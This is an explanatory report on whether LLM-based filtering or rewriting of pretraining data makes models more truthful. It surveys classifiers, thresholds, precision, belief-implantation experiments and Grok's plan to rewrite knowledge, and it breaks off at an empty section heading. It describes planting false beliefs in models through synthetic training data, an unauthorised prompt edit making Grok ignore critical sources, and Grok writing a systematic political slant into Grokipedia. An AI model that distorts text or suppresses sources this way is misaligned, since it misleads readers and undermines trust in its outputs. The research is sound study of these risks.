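# Filtering training data with a language model: whether it makes a model's answers truer, and what it costs

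## What an LLM filter does and what counts as correcting a model

Training-data filtering is the selection of the text from which a language model learns. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, collect far more web text than they use. Before training, they discard much of it, such as duplicates, boilerplate and toxic language. For years they mostly used simple rules to do this. The rules for C4, an early web dataset, removed every line that lacked closing punctuation. Developers now often leave the decision to another language model, which grades documents against a written instruction. The instruction is usually about quality, such as whether a page is educational. Developers could just as easily ask whether a page deals with bioweapons, whether its statements are true, or whether it contradicts a government. This has led to the hope that filtering could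 make a model's answers truer, which is also behind a plan to have the chatbot Grok rewrite human knowledge.

### How text becomes an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. After many sentences like "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model gives "Canberra" a high probability after the first five words, and a user who asks for the capital gets the right answer. A page that names Sydney as the capital makes "Sydney" more probable in the same way, because the procedure fits the model to whatever tends to come next in the corpus, the whole body of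 training text, without separately checking whether it is true.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined a model at six checkpoints during training and found that how often a fact occurs in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. This link appears early and strengthens as training continues. Frequency is a less reliable predictor for any single fact. In the experiments of *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer.

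The wrong answer can also be the more frequent one in the training data. *PretrainRL* (2026), from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, traces many factual errors to an unbalanced corpus that leaves a model with a "low-probability truth" and a "high-probability falsehood". During pretraining, its method searches for falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability and lowers that probability, so that the true statement can become more likely. A filter for false text would instead reduce the imbalance in the data. It would help only where the corpus contains the true statement, since deleting claims that Sydney is Australia's capital does not add the fact that the capital is Canberra.

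### The judge, the classifier and the threshold

The most direct filter would have a capable LLM, the judge, read every document. Web corpora contain billions of documents, and *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting an LLM on all of them as too expensive to scale. The common solution is to have the judge grade a sample, then train a much smaller model, called a distilled classifier, to reproduce the judge's grades on everything else. Essential AI did this for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 23.6 billion documents. It used a judge with 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) to label examples, trained a classifier one sixty-fourth that size on those labels, and ran the classifier on the whole dataset. The classifier's agreement with other annotators, as Essential AI measured it, was within 3% of the judge's.

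A classifier usually gives a score, so the developer must choose a threshold above which the filter removes a document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons. An LLM extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, and refinement left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any training document with two or more of these terms went on to a classifier, which scored it in chunks, and the filter removed the document if any chunk scored above the threshold. In the last phase of pretraining, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents, and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. At the lower threshold, the filter discarded text that the classifier gave barely more than a 1% probability of being on the unwanted topics. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred losing harmless biology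 to letting the target material through.

A filter can also rewrite texts instead of removing them. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) proposes steering models through their training data by having an LLM score each text from 0 to 100 against a principle that the user writes. The filter removes texts that score above a high threshold and has an LLM rewrite those that score between that threshold and a lower one. Clarke uses deceptive content as his worked example. He wrote a small program that does the scoring and rewriting but trained no model on the resulting data, so the proposal doesn't show whether such a model would behave differently. He also concedes that a model that never saw deceptive language might be worse at detecting it.

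### Subjects, falsehoods and disapproved views

The same judge, classifier and threshold can serve three quite different jobs, and they ask different things of the judge.

To remove a subject such as filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, the judge has to identify what each page is about, but not whether its sentences are correct. A list of technical words is already enough to sort many of the pages.

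The statement that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 is false, because he joined. But it has the vocabulary, tone and grammar of ordinary sports reporting, and a correct report would share nearly all its words. To remove it as a falsehood, the judge needs information about what happened.

Suppose finally that a ministry forbids criticism of a dam and a page calls the dam a mistake. An LLM judge can remove the page without knowing anything about dams, because it only needs to read the page and apply the ministry's rule. The criticism may be well founded, or it may be an opinion that is neither true nor false. A perfectly accurate filter for disapproved views would remove it either way.

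LLMs have so far been much better at recognising topics than at checking facts unaided. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims on which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already ruled. Standard models did poorly, models that reason at length before answering did little better, and web search brought only moderate gains, although PolitiFact's verdicts were on the web. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries directly raised the score by 233% on average. Newer models probably know more, but it is harder to get around the need for someone to have already investigated the claim and written up the answer, which nobody has done for most sentences on the web.

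A limited form of truth label exists at web scale: "technical correctness" is one of the twelve labels that Essential AI's classifier assigned to each document. The developers evaluated the labels by agreement between annotators and by usefulness in training. Two annotators can agree on a wrong grade, however, and the training results do not isolate the effect of the correctness label. After further training on mathematics pages chosen partly for correctness, a model with 2.3 billion parameters answered 21.3% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, against 4.8% after further training on general web text. But the filter also selected for subject and visible reasoning. Another selection, which took everything labelled mathematics and ranked it with a separate mathematics classifier, reached 22.4% without using the correctness label.

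A method from Busa-Fekete and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that a small classifier can learn a judge's knowledge of the facts. Instead of training a classifier, they group documents by similarity of content, have the judge grade a sample from each group, and keep or discard the whole group if the grades nearly all agree. Otherwise they split the group and sample again. This saves work only if similar documents tend to deserve the same grade, as they do when the prompt measures educational value, which theirs did, or subject matter. The true and the false report about Dustin Johnson would land in the same group, so the method would keep splitting until the judge had read almost everything. A distilled classifier would probably have a similar problem, since it can learn what unreliable pages look like but has little room to store facts about what happened.

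Filtering may also affect the trained model differently across the three jobs. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked against biological knowledge, while other groups had found it unreliable against toxic or compliant behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that scientific knowledge can be filtered out because it is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on particular documents. A false belief fits neither description neatly. It has precise content, as a scientific fact does, but a popular misconception may appear in any kind of text, and a model can also produce errors that nobody wrote down.

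### Precision, recall and rare targets

Two numbers describe how well a filter sorts. Recall is the share of the non-compliant text, the text that breaks the rule, that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the removed text that really was non-compliant. Lowering the threshold raises recall, and it usually lowers precision because more innocent documents fall above the line. The F1 score combines the two in their harmonic mean:

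F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by removing everything. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, tested alone on expert-labelled papers, had a recall of 98.02%, a precision of 58.28% and an F1 of 73.10%. When they added ordinary web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, recall hardly changed, but precision fell to 44.02%.

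Precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. Imagine a corpus of 1 billion documents of which 0.1%, or 1 million, are non-compliant. A filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one compliant document in a hundred. It catches 950,000 non-compliant documents and misses 50,000. It also removes 1% of the 999 million compliant documents, which is about 10 million. Of everything it throws out, only about 9% broke the rule. With recall held at 95%, the false-positive rate decides the outcome:

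| False-positive rate | Compliant documents lost | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990,000 | 8.7% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 48.7% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 99,900 | 90.5% | 93% |

A filter with low precision may do little harm, depending on which documents it wrongly removes. The worst filter in the table discards only about 1% of the corpus, and it cuts the non-compliant share of what remains from 0.1% to about 0.005%. A developer might hardly notice the loss of those 10 million documents if they were a random sample of the web, but they rarely are, because a filter errs most often on text that resembles its target. A weapons filter loses ordinary virology, and a filter for medical falsehoods would lose accurate medical text.

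Busa-Fekete and colleagues say that a good filter should leave the kept text much better than the original corpus and the discarded text much worse. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, compliant documents make up 99.9% of the original corpus and still make up 91% of the discarded documents.

The 50,000 misses also matter, but how much depends on how they are distributed across false claims, which recall does not measure. If they are spread over thousands of claims, each claim is left with a few mentions, but if they all repeat one claim, it still appears 50,000 times in the training data.

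Precision on a test set is also a poor guide to precision on a corpus with a different mix of documents. In the held-out test data of O'Brien and colleagues, more than a third of the documents (10,809 of 30,330) concerned the forbidden topics, and many of the others were biology papers, which are easy to confuse with documents on those topics. The blocklist flagged only 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining corpus. Precision figures for truth filters can mislead in the same way, because collections of fact-checked claims contain far more falsehoods than a random page does.

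### When a model counts as corrected

A developer who wants truer answers has to test the answers, because a more accurate training set does not always produce a more accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of filtering text for finetuning, a shorter round of training that follows pretraining. One kept only claims supported by outside documents, and the other kept claims supported by the model's own internal judgement. Judged against the outside documents, the second method let more errors through, yet the model trained on its output produced more factual text by the same standard. This result may not carry over to pretraining, where a model acquires most of its facts.

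Correcting a model is often described as changing its beliefs. In this report, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and reasons from it consistently across differently worded questions. This definition does not imply that the model is conscious. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets three stricter criteria. The claim should generalise, meaning that the model uses it in tasks that never mention it. It should be robust, surviving the model's own scrutiny and an opponent's arguments. Finally, the model's internal activity when it processes the claim should resemble its activity on statements it treats as true.

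Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Asking the model for the temperature tests very little, so they also asked it for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a simpler score for false beliefs, the average of three tests. In one test, the model reads descriptions of two worlds, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, and has to reason about which is more likely.

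The extra tests catch cases that a quiz would miss. When Slocum and colleagues only instructed a model, in its prompt, to accept a false fact, the model used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it in debate. They also trained a model to hold that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. That model applied the false law to physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. By the working definition, neither model fully believes the claim it was given, although a few direct questions would have suggested that both did.

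A wrong or missing answer can also have several causes, and filtering does not act on all of them. A model may lack the fact, either because the corpus never contained it or because the model did not learn it in training. It may have the fact but not state it, as when developers train a chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens. Or it may state something false instead. Removing a subject from the training data is meant to produce a model that lacks the fact. Removing falsehoods is meant to correct a model that states them, and it succeeds only if the model then gives the true answer, not if it merely stops answering.

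These conditions are hard to tell apart on ordinary web text, because a model can sometimes guess a fact about a person from the surrounding sentence without having learned it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) therefore trained models on invented biographies, written so that only learned knowledge could explain a correct prediction of certain tokens.

A model's failure to answer a question is equally poor evidence that it doesn't know the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports experiments that wrote facts into a model in twenty successive updates. Afterwards, the model could no longer answer questions about many of them. Yet for facts taught by repeating a single statement, that statement kept a median of 69% of the gain in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) that the original update had produced.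 Among the facts in this group for which the model failed every strict question, 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later.

Further training reveals knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answers. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining consistently fail within several hundred steps of finetuning or fewer. A model that has to learn a subject from scratch should need many more steps.

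### Hard cases for a truth filter

Even a judge with perfect knowledge of the world would have to decide what a document asserts, because much text contains false sentences without asserting them. A detective novel, for example, may say that its hero lives at a London address where no such person ever lived. Removing such text as false would remove much of literature, along with the model's ability to answer questions about it. Satire is harder to judge because it deliberately copies the form of news, and the signs that it is satire may be in the publication's name or a line near the end. A filter that scores documents in chunks and acts on the worst score, as the biology filter does, would often judge satire by a chunk that contains none of those signs.

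Filters have the same difficulty with text that quotes a false claim to debunk it, and their errors do the most harm there. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. A fact-checker who writes that the claim "the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" is inaccurate mentions the claim in order to reject it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers can make this distinction. GPT-4, the best model tested, labelled 10.21% of such rebuttals as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo mislabelled 22.11%, and a small classifier trained to detect fake news mislabelled 97.93%. GPT-4's errors came fairly clearly from confusing mention with use. Across rebuttals of misinformation and of hate speech, it wrongly flagged 15.78% of those in which it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 4.54% of those in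 which it had correctly identified the mention. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

All of these models are now old, and a current judge would very likely do better. The small classifier's figure is more worrying for a web-scale filter, where a small classifier scores most of the text, though one distilled from a good judge would not necessarily fail so badly. A filter with this fault would delete corrections along with the errors they correct, which could leave the remaining copies of a false claim with nothing in the corpus to rebut them.

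Some statements were true when written but are now out of date, such as a 1995 textbook's listing of Pluto as the ninth planet. A judge that removes the textbook also removes evidence of what astronomers then believed, and rewriting the sentence to match current usage would make the book a false record of its time. A judge can also wrongly reject recent news, because its training data ends at some date. Slocum and colleagues tested claims about surprising events that happened after their model's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The unmodified model tended to favor the false version, in which the event had not happened, because that version was more plausible given its training data. A judge with the same gap would remove accurate reports and keep outdated ones.

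Contested questions may have no settled answer. Economists disagree about how many jobs are lost when the minimum wage rises, and historians disagree about what caused the First World War. If the instruction allows only "true" or "false", the judge has to label one side false, and the filter then removes views rather than known errors. Allowing the judge to answer "disputed" avoids this, but someone must still decide which disputes are genuine.

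## The plan to have Grok rewrite human knowledge, and the experiments closest to it

In June 2025 Elon Musk proposed using Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to correct the training data for its successor. As The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, Musk said that a coming version, Grok 3.5 or perhaps Grok 4, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain the model on the result because, he said, models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

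Adding missing information requires more of a model than filtering, which only requires it to recognise bad documents. The model has to identify what is missing and write it correctly.

The proposal also mixed removing falsehoods with promoting particular views. Musk asked users of X, his social network, to submit "divisive facts" for the training, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true. Even if every submission were true, adding them to the corpus could give a skewed picture, because people would have chosen them for being divisive. A judge that checked each statement separately would not detect that skew.

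### Changing the prompt and changing the training data

A developer can change a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt to make the chatbot ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed the edit, called it unauthorised and reversed it. Training on new data, by contrast, changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when the prompt is removed, and reversing them takes further training or a return to an older model.

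When Grok's answer to a question differs from last month's, users usually can't tell what kind of change caused it. Publishing the system prompt helps only partly, since xAI can also alter responses through updates on its servers. A proper test of Musk's plan would compare a model trained on the original corpus with one trained on the rewritten version, keeping the prompt and everything else the same. xAI does not appear to have published such a comparison. It has released several Grok models since June 2025, but it is unclear whether any were trained on a rewritten corpus and, if so, how much of the text Grok rewrote and under what instructions.

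### Grokipedia as a sample of the rewriting

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, offers the best public view of how Grok rewrites reference text. Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes, while readers can only suggest corrections. Grokipedia began with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). It is a product for readers, and comparing it with Wikipedia can show what Grok changes but not what a model trained on Grokipedia would say.

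In many articles Grok changed little. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles they collected carried over Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence. These were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia originals, compared with 77% for the others. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources as Wikipedia and relied more on academic and government ones, but a smaller share of its sources came from sites rated reliable. Wikipedia's editors supplied some of the ratings, so the standard may favour Wikipedia. That hardly explains why Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, though these are a tiny fraction of its citations. English Wikipedia cited neither site.

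Most comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia have measured political slant. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four LLMs (Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek) rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. In their ratings, Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right and penalised socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured.

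Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a classifier for political text rather than a general LLM to estimate how likely the author of each sentence was to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republican politicians' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, against 53% of Democrats' biographies. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, those who were more conservative had biographies that read as more conservative on both sites, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The shift was not clearly larger for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may be writing about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

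If so, a model can introduce a systematic distortion that nobody asked for. It may also be hard to spot, because the average shift across all 98,013 biographies the researchers could match was only 0.002, compared with 0.126 for the average Republican politician's biography. But the classifier can't fully separate taking a side from describing someone's position, so part of the difference may come from Grokipedia including more about what politicians believe.

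A text's slant is also weak evidence of whether it is true. One pair of sentences in the study concerns Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, who signed an abortion law in 2019. Both encyclopedias report the signing, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier rated the two sentences as near opposites, yet a fact-checker could pass both. Evidence on plain errors is thinner. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Adair judges that Grokipedia has many errors but credits the AI with finding details in obscure parts of the web. This is a journalist's assessment, not an error rate, and we would need error rates for both encyclopedias to tell whether Grok's rewriting made the text truer.

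The project also had trouble keeping its text true as facts changed. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, but no decisions on suggested edits after late April. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public on 12 June, and weeks later its Grokipedia article still did not mention this, although several users had submitted the correction. The researchers compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no change to the body text. They could not tell whether xAI was preparing a large revision or had given up on the project.

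### What the plan assumes

The plan can make Grok's answers truer only if three conditions hold. The judge's verdicts on which statements are true must be more accurate than the corpus is on average. The judge's mistakes must be largely independent of the corpus's mistakes, so that it is often right where the corpus is wrong. And the retrained model's answers must reflect the corrected text.

How accurate the judge has to be depends on whether flagged statements are deleted or rewritten. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 factual statements, of which 9,500 are true, and a judge flags 400 of the false statements (80%) and 475 of the true ones (5%). If the developer deletes everything flagged, 9,025 true and 100 false statements remain, and the share of true statements rises from 95% to 98.9%. If the judge instead replaces each flagged statement with what it takes to be the correct version, it fixes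 400 errors and, in the worst case, creates 475 new ones. The share of true statements then falls to about 94.3%.

Deleting the statements a judge flags raises a corpus's average accuracy as long as the judge flags false statements at a higher rate than true ones. Rewriting, which is what Musk proposed, raises it only if the judge corrects more false statements than it makes true ones false, and this gets harder the more accurate the corpus already is.

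The example also assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across all claims. If the judge makes the same mistake as most pages on a topic, it will flag the minority that are correct, and removing them leaves the misconception in a larger share of the remaining pages. A judge with excellent average accuracy could therefore still make the corpus worse on the questions where it most needed correcting.

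The third premise has more support than the first two. Models tend to recall what is repeated in their training data, and Slocum and colleagues' experiments with planted facts suggest that text written by one model can change what another asserts.

### How well models recognise false statements

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR ran a small test that bears directly on the first premise. They were looking for a model to judge factuality. They took 200 passages from SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus of mostly web text, and used several prompts to ask three LLMs whether each passage contained hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. The table gives the share of passages that each LLM labelled a "definite hallucination" when it had no reference text for comparison.

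| Judge | Passage must follow logically from the preceding text | Only false, self-contradictory or implausible statements count | Prompt also tolerates invention and odd storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.0% | 31.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

The prompt in the middle column comes closest to a truth filter. Such a filter would delete or rewrite nearly a third of these passages with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, but only one in 200 with Llama, so at least one of the two judges must be far from right. Tan and colleagues inspected the verdicts by hand and thought GPT-4o's were the best, but on these human-written passages GPT-OSS-120B agreed with GPT-4o only about 55% of the time on average. The judges saw short fragments and had no search engine, and all three models are now old. Stronger models would probably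 agree more often, though that alone wouldn't show they were right.

How a developer words the question also matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether models object to statements they can recognise as false. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy into statements, 2,685 false and 895 true, divided equally among English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They gave the statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student wanted study resources related to the statement, or a professor wanted academic papers.

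When the user was looking for information, 65.3% of replies contained some objection to the user's statement. The model mixed objection with affirmation in 29.4% of all these replies, and in 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models objected more often when asked directly whether the statement was true, though the gap was smaller for the two Qwen 3.5 models than for the others. The word "wait" appeared in more than 95% of these two models' written reasoning, usually where they stopped to check the user's claim.

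A model rewriting an article has a task somewhere between these prompts. If told to improve the text, it may leave errors that it would have caught if asked about each claim in turn. Asking about each claim is safer but multiplies the number of calls to the judge. The models also objected less to statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. This is generally sensible, but it would make them more likely to leave errors in documents that look authoritative.

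Four of the seven models explicitly refuted false statements less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English, so a judge might correct a multilingual corpus unevenly. Starting each reply with "Wait a minute" made models object more often, and in English some then caught false statements as often as when questioned directly. But some of the extra objections were to true statements, much as lowering a filter's threshold raises its recall and reduces its precision.

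The study suggests that a judge's knowledge limits how much it will correct, and that its corrections can fall well short of that limit. It doesn't settle how accurate these models would be on the web, because exam questions have one agreed answer and most of the topics are well covered in textbooks.

### The circularity objection

An objection in principle to the second premise is that the judge learned what it knows from much the same text it is supposed to correct. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but an early article gave the year as 1931, fifty later pages copied the error, and only two pages have the right year. A judge trained on those pages will probably learn the wrong year and change the two correct pages to match.

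The data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, makes the objection precise. If a judge was trained only on the corpus, its rewrite depends only on the corpus and chance, and such processing cannot increase the information that the text carries about the world. Even if Grok rewrote the corpus ten times, it would add no information about the bridge that the original pages lacked.

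But a corpus often contains evidence that a model misses if it just repeats the most frequent claim. The pages may include a newspaper report from the opening day, and a judge that recognises it as a first-hand source can prefer it to fifty copies of a mistake. Tan and colleagues make the related argument, for their own method, that a trained model has absorbed information from its whole training set and can apply it to each document. Using evidence this way works best where errors are scattered, because pages with independent errors contradict each other while accurate pages agree. It fails where the pages copy one error and nothing in the corpus exposes it.

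Circularity doesn't prove that the plan must fail, because a judge need not rely on its training data. It can work out a sum, run a program or use a proof checker to verify a theorem step by step, and the result then doesn't depend on how many web pages give the wrong answer. It can also search for documents that the corpus lacks and compare sources with each other. These tools could give it information that its training text lacked.

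The reply is strongest for mathematics and code, where a check can show whether an answer is right. To confirm when a bridge was built, the judge needs an archive. For most political and historical claims, search returns more text written by people, and the judge must again decide whom to trust. Web search helped only moderately in DeVerna and Yan's fact-checking tests. For Grokipedia, Grok found twice as many citations as Wikipedia has, but a smaller share of them were reliable.

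Search can also lead a model back to its own work. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reported a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis which found that Grok increasingly both suggested and approved Grokipedia's edits. In DiResta and Robertson's larger sample, Grok's automated systems made 57.8% of all edit requests. Other models also cite Grokipedia. An analysis from March 2026 counted about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. If a judge searches the web and finds Grok's claim both on Grokipedia and in another chatbot's answer that cites Grokipedia, both results come from the same source.

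### Rewarding a model for agreeing with a judge

The closest published experiment to Musk's plan is Self-Improving Pretraining, by Tan and colleagues. They split each training document into a beginning and a 128-token continuation. The model being trained writes 16 continuations of its own, rather than only learning to predict the original one. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores them 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one, and also scores their general quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the best-scoring continuation more probable relative to the worst. The model being trained was a small Llama 2, with 1.4 billion parameters, that had already gone through ordinary pretraining.

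Its average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. The new score was about 31% higher than the 44.0 reached with ordinary further training on the same corpus. The factuality reward seems responsible for the gain, since a model rewarded only for quality scored 43.6.

This experiment is a limited test of truth because the judge compared each continuation with the original text from the corpus and was told to treat that text as accurate. The judge could also draw on its general knowledge, but a continuation that contradicted the original counted as a definite hallucination, so a model could be penalised for correcting a web page's mistake. Musk's plan differs in that a model would correct the corpus rather than be judged against it.

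The other limit is that GPT-OSS-120B, the judge used in training, also graded five of the seven factuality tests. Those five include the largest gains, such as a score of 63.5 on new passages from the training corpus, compared with 35.4 after ordinary further training. The grading used reference texts, including Wikipedia passages, so the scores don't depend only on the judge's own knowledge. But a model trained with a judge may learn to write in ways that judge rates highly, such as using vaguer sentences that are harder to fault.

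A larger model's results add to this doubt. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 26.3 on the factuality tests, well below the untrained small model's 42.3, although it clearly knew more. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 66.4 and the small model scored 26.4, where guessing would give about 25. The factuality average must therefore depend on a good deal besides knowledge.

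The remaining two tests are multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their answers are fixed, so they need no judge. The small model scored 27.7 and 42.5, compared with 21.5 and 35.5 after ordinary further training, which brought it close to the 8-billion-parameter model. This is modest evidence of truer answers. On MMLU the gain was only from 26.7 to 27.9, so the method probably taught the model to avoid some false statements without teaching it many new facts.

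Tan and colleagues trained models on rewritten text to make them safer. A second model rewrote unsafe continuations and copied safe ones, and the researchers trained a model from scratch on the output. That model's average safety score was 96.7, against 85.2 for a model trained on the original text. This supports the premise that a model learns what a rewriter puts into its training data. However, the rewriting did not require checking whether anything was true, and the researchers used no rewriter in their factuality experiment.

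### Training on answers already known to be true

The Alibaba method *PretrainRL* avoids the need for a judge of truth by taking its answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its developers find the probable falsehoods by having the model generate many answers to each question, then train it on pairs of a true and a false answer, minimising

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(true) / p₀(true)) − log(p(false) / p₀(false))]) + λ × L

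Here p is the probability that the model currently gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to the difference. The first part of the loss is DPO again. It falls as the true answer becomes more likely relative to the false one, so it can fall just because the false answer becomes less likely, even if the true one stays improbable. The second part, L, is the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer, and λ sets its weight.

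On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works, accuracy rose from 13.05% to 37.69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 19.41% to 63.44% for one with 14 billion. Further tests on the smaller model used each part of the loss separately. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy to 29.97%, more than two thirds of the full gain. The DPO part, which lowers the probability of falsehoods, reduced accuracy to 9.67% on its own, so it helped only in combination with training on correct answers. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, however, training on correct answers alone reduced accuracy from 23.66% to 13.40%, while the full method raised it to 50.16%.

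These answers are truer by a standard independent of any LLM, which Tan and colleagues can claim for only two of their tests. But the developers trained the model on the PopQA questions themselves, repeated three times, and describe no set of questions held back for testing. The results therefore mainly measure how well the model memorised answers it had been given, and give little reason to expect truer answers to other questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's score also fell from 71.80 to 66.07 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and fell slightly on three of four other benchmarks. Its score rose on the fourth, a mathematics test.

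The developers blame factual errors on an unbalanced corpus, and this explanation is as relevant to Musk's plan as their results. In their example, a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones. A model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand, and so give a false answer even though every sentence in its corpus was true. Deleting errors would not help that model, but adding more text about brand B might, if the writer knew the shoes were blue.

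## The price of reading a whole corpus: FineWeb-Edu and larger judges

A model has to read a whole corpus to filter or rewrite it, and web corpora run to trillions of tokens. Most developers keep the cost down by using a distilled classifier instead of a large judge. The best-documented early example is FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages that the company Hugging Face released in 2024.

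### How FineWeb-Edu selects pages

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They had already cut it from about 36 trillion tokens by removing near-duplicates and applying simple rules.

They then had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model, score 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They prompted it to add up points criterion by criterion. They also told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

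Penedo and colleagues then trained the small classifier. They used an existing embedding model, unchanged, to turn each page into a list of numbers that summarises its content. They then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of the scored pages to predict the judge's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier reached an F1 of 82% at separating pages that score 3 or more from the rest. This F1 measures agreement with the judge, Llama, whose scores they treated as correct.

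Finally, running the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of the original. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built from FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning tests against performance on other tests, such as completing everyday sentences.

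A model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for a model of the same size trained on as many tokens of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The filter raised the share of right answers, but the judge had graded pages for teaching value without checking whether their statements were true, and the gain may simply come from more text about the subjects of the exams.

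Running the classifier took a small part of the project's compute. Penedo and colleagues also trained more than 70 models to compare design choices for the two datasets, which took an estimated 80,000 H100-hours, about 13 times as many as the classifier.

### What later filters changed

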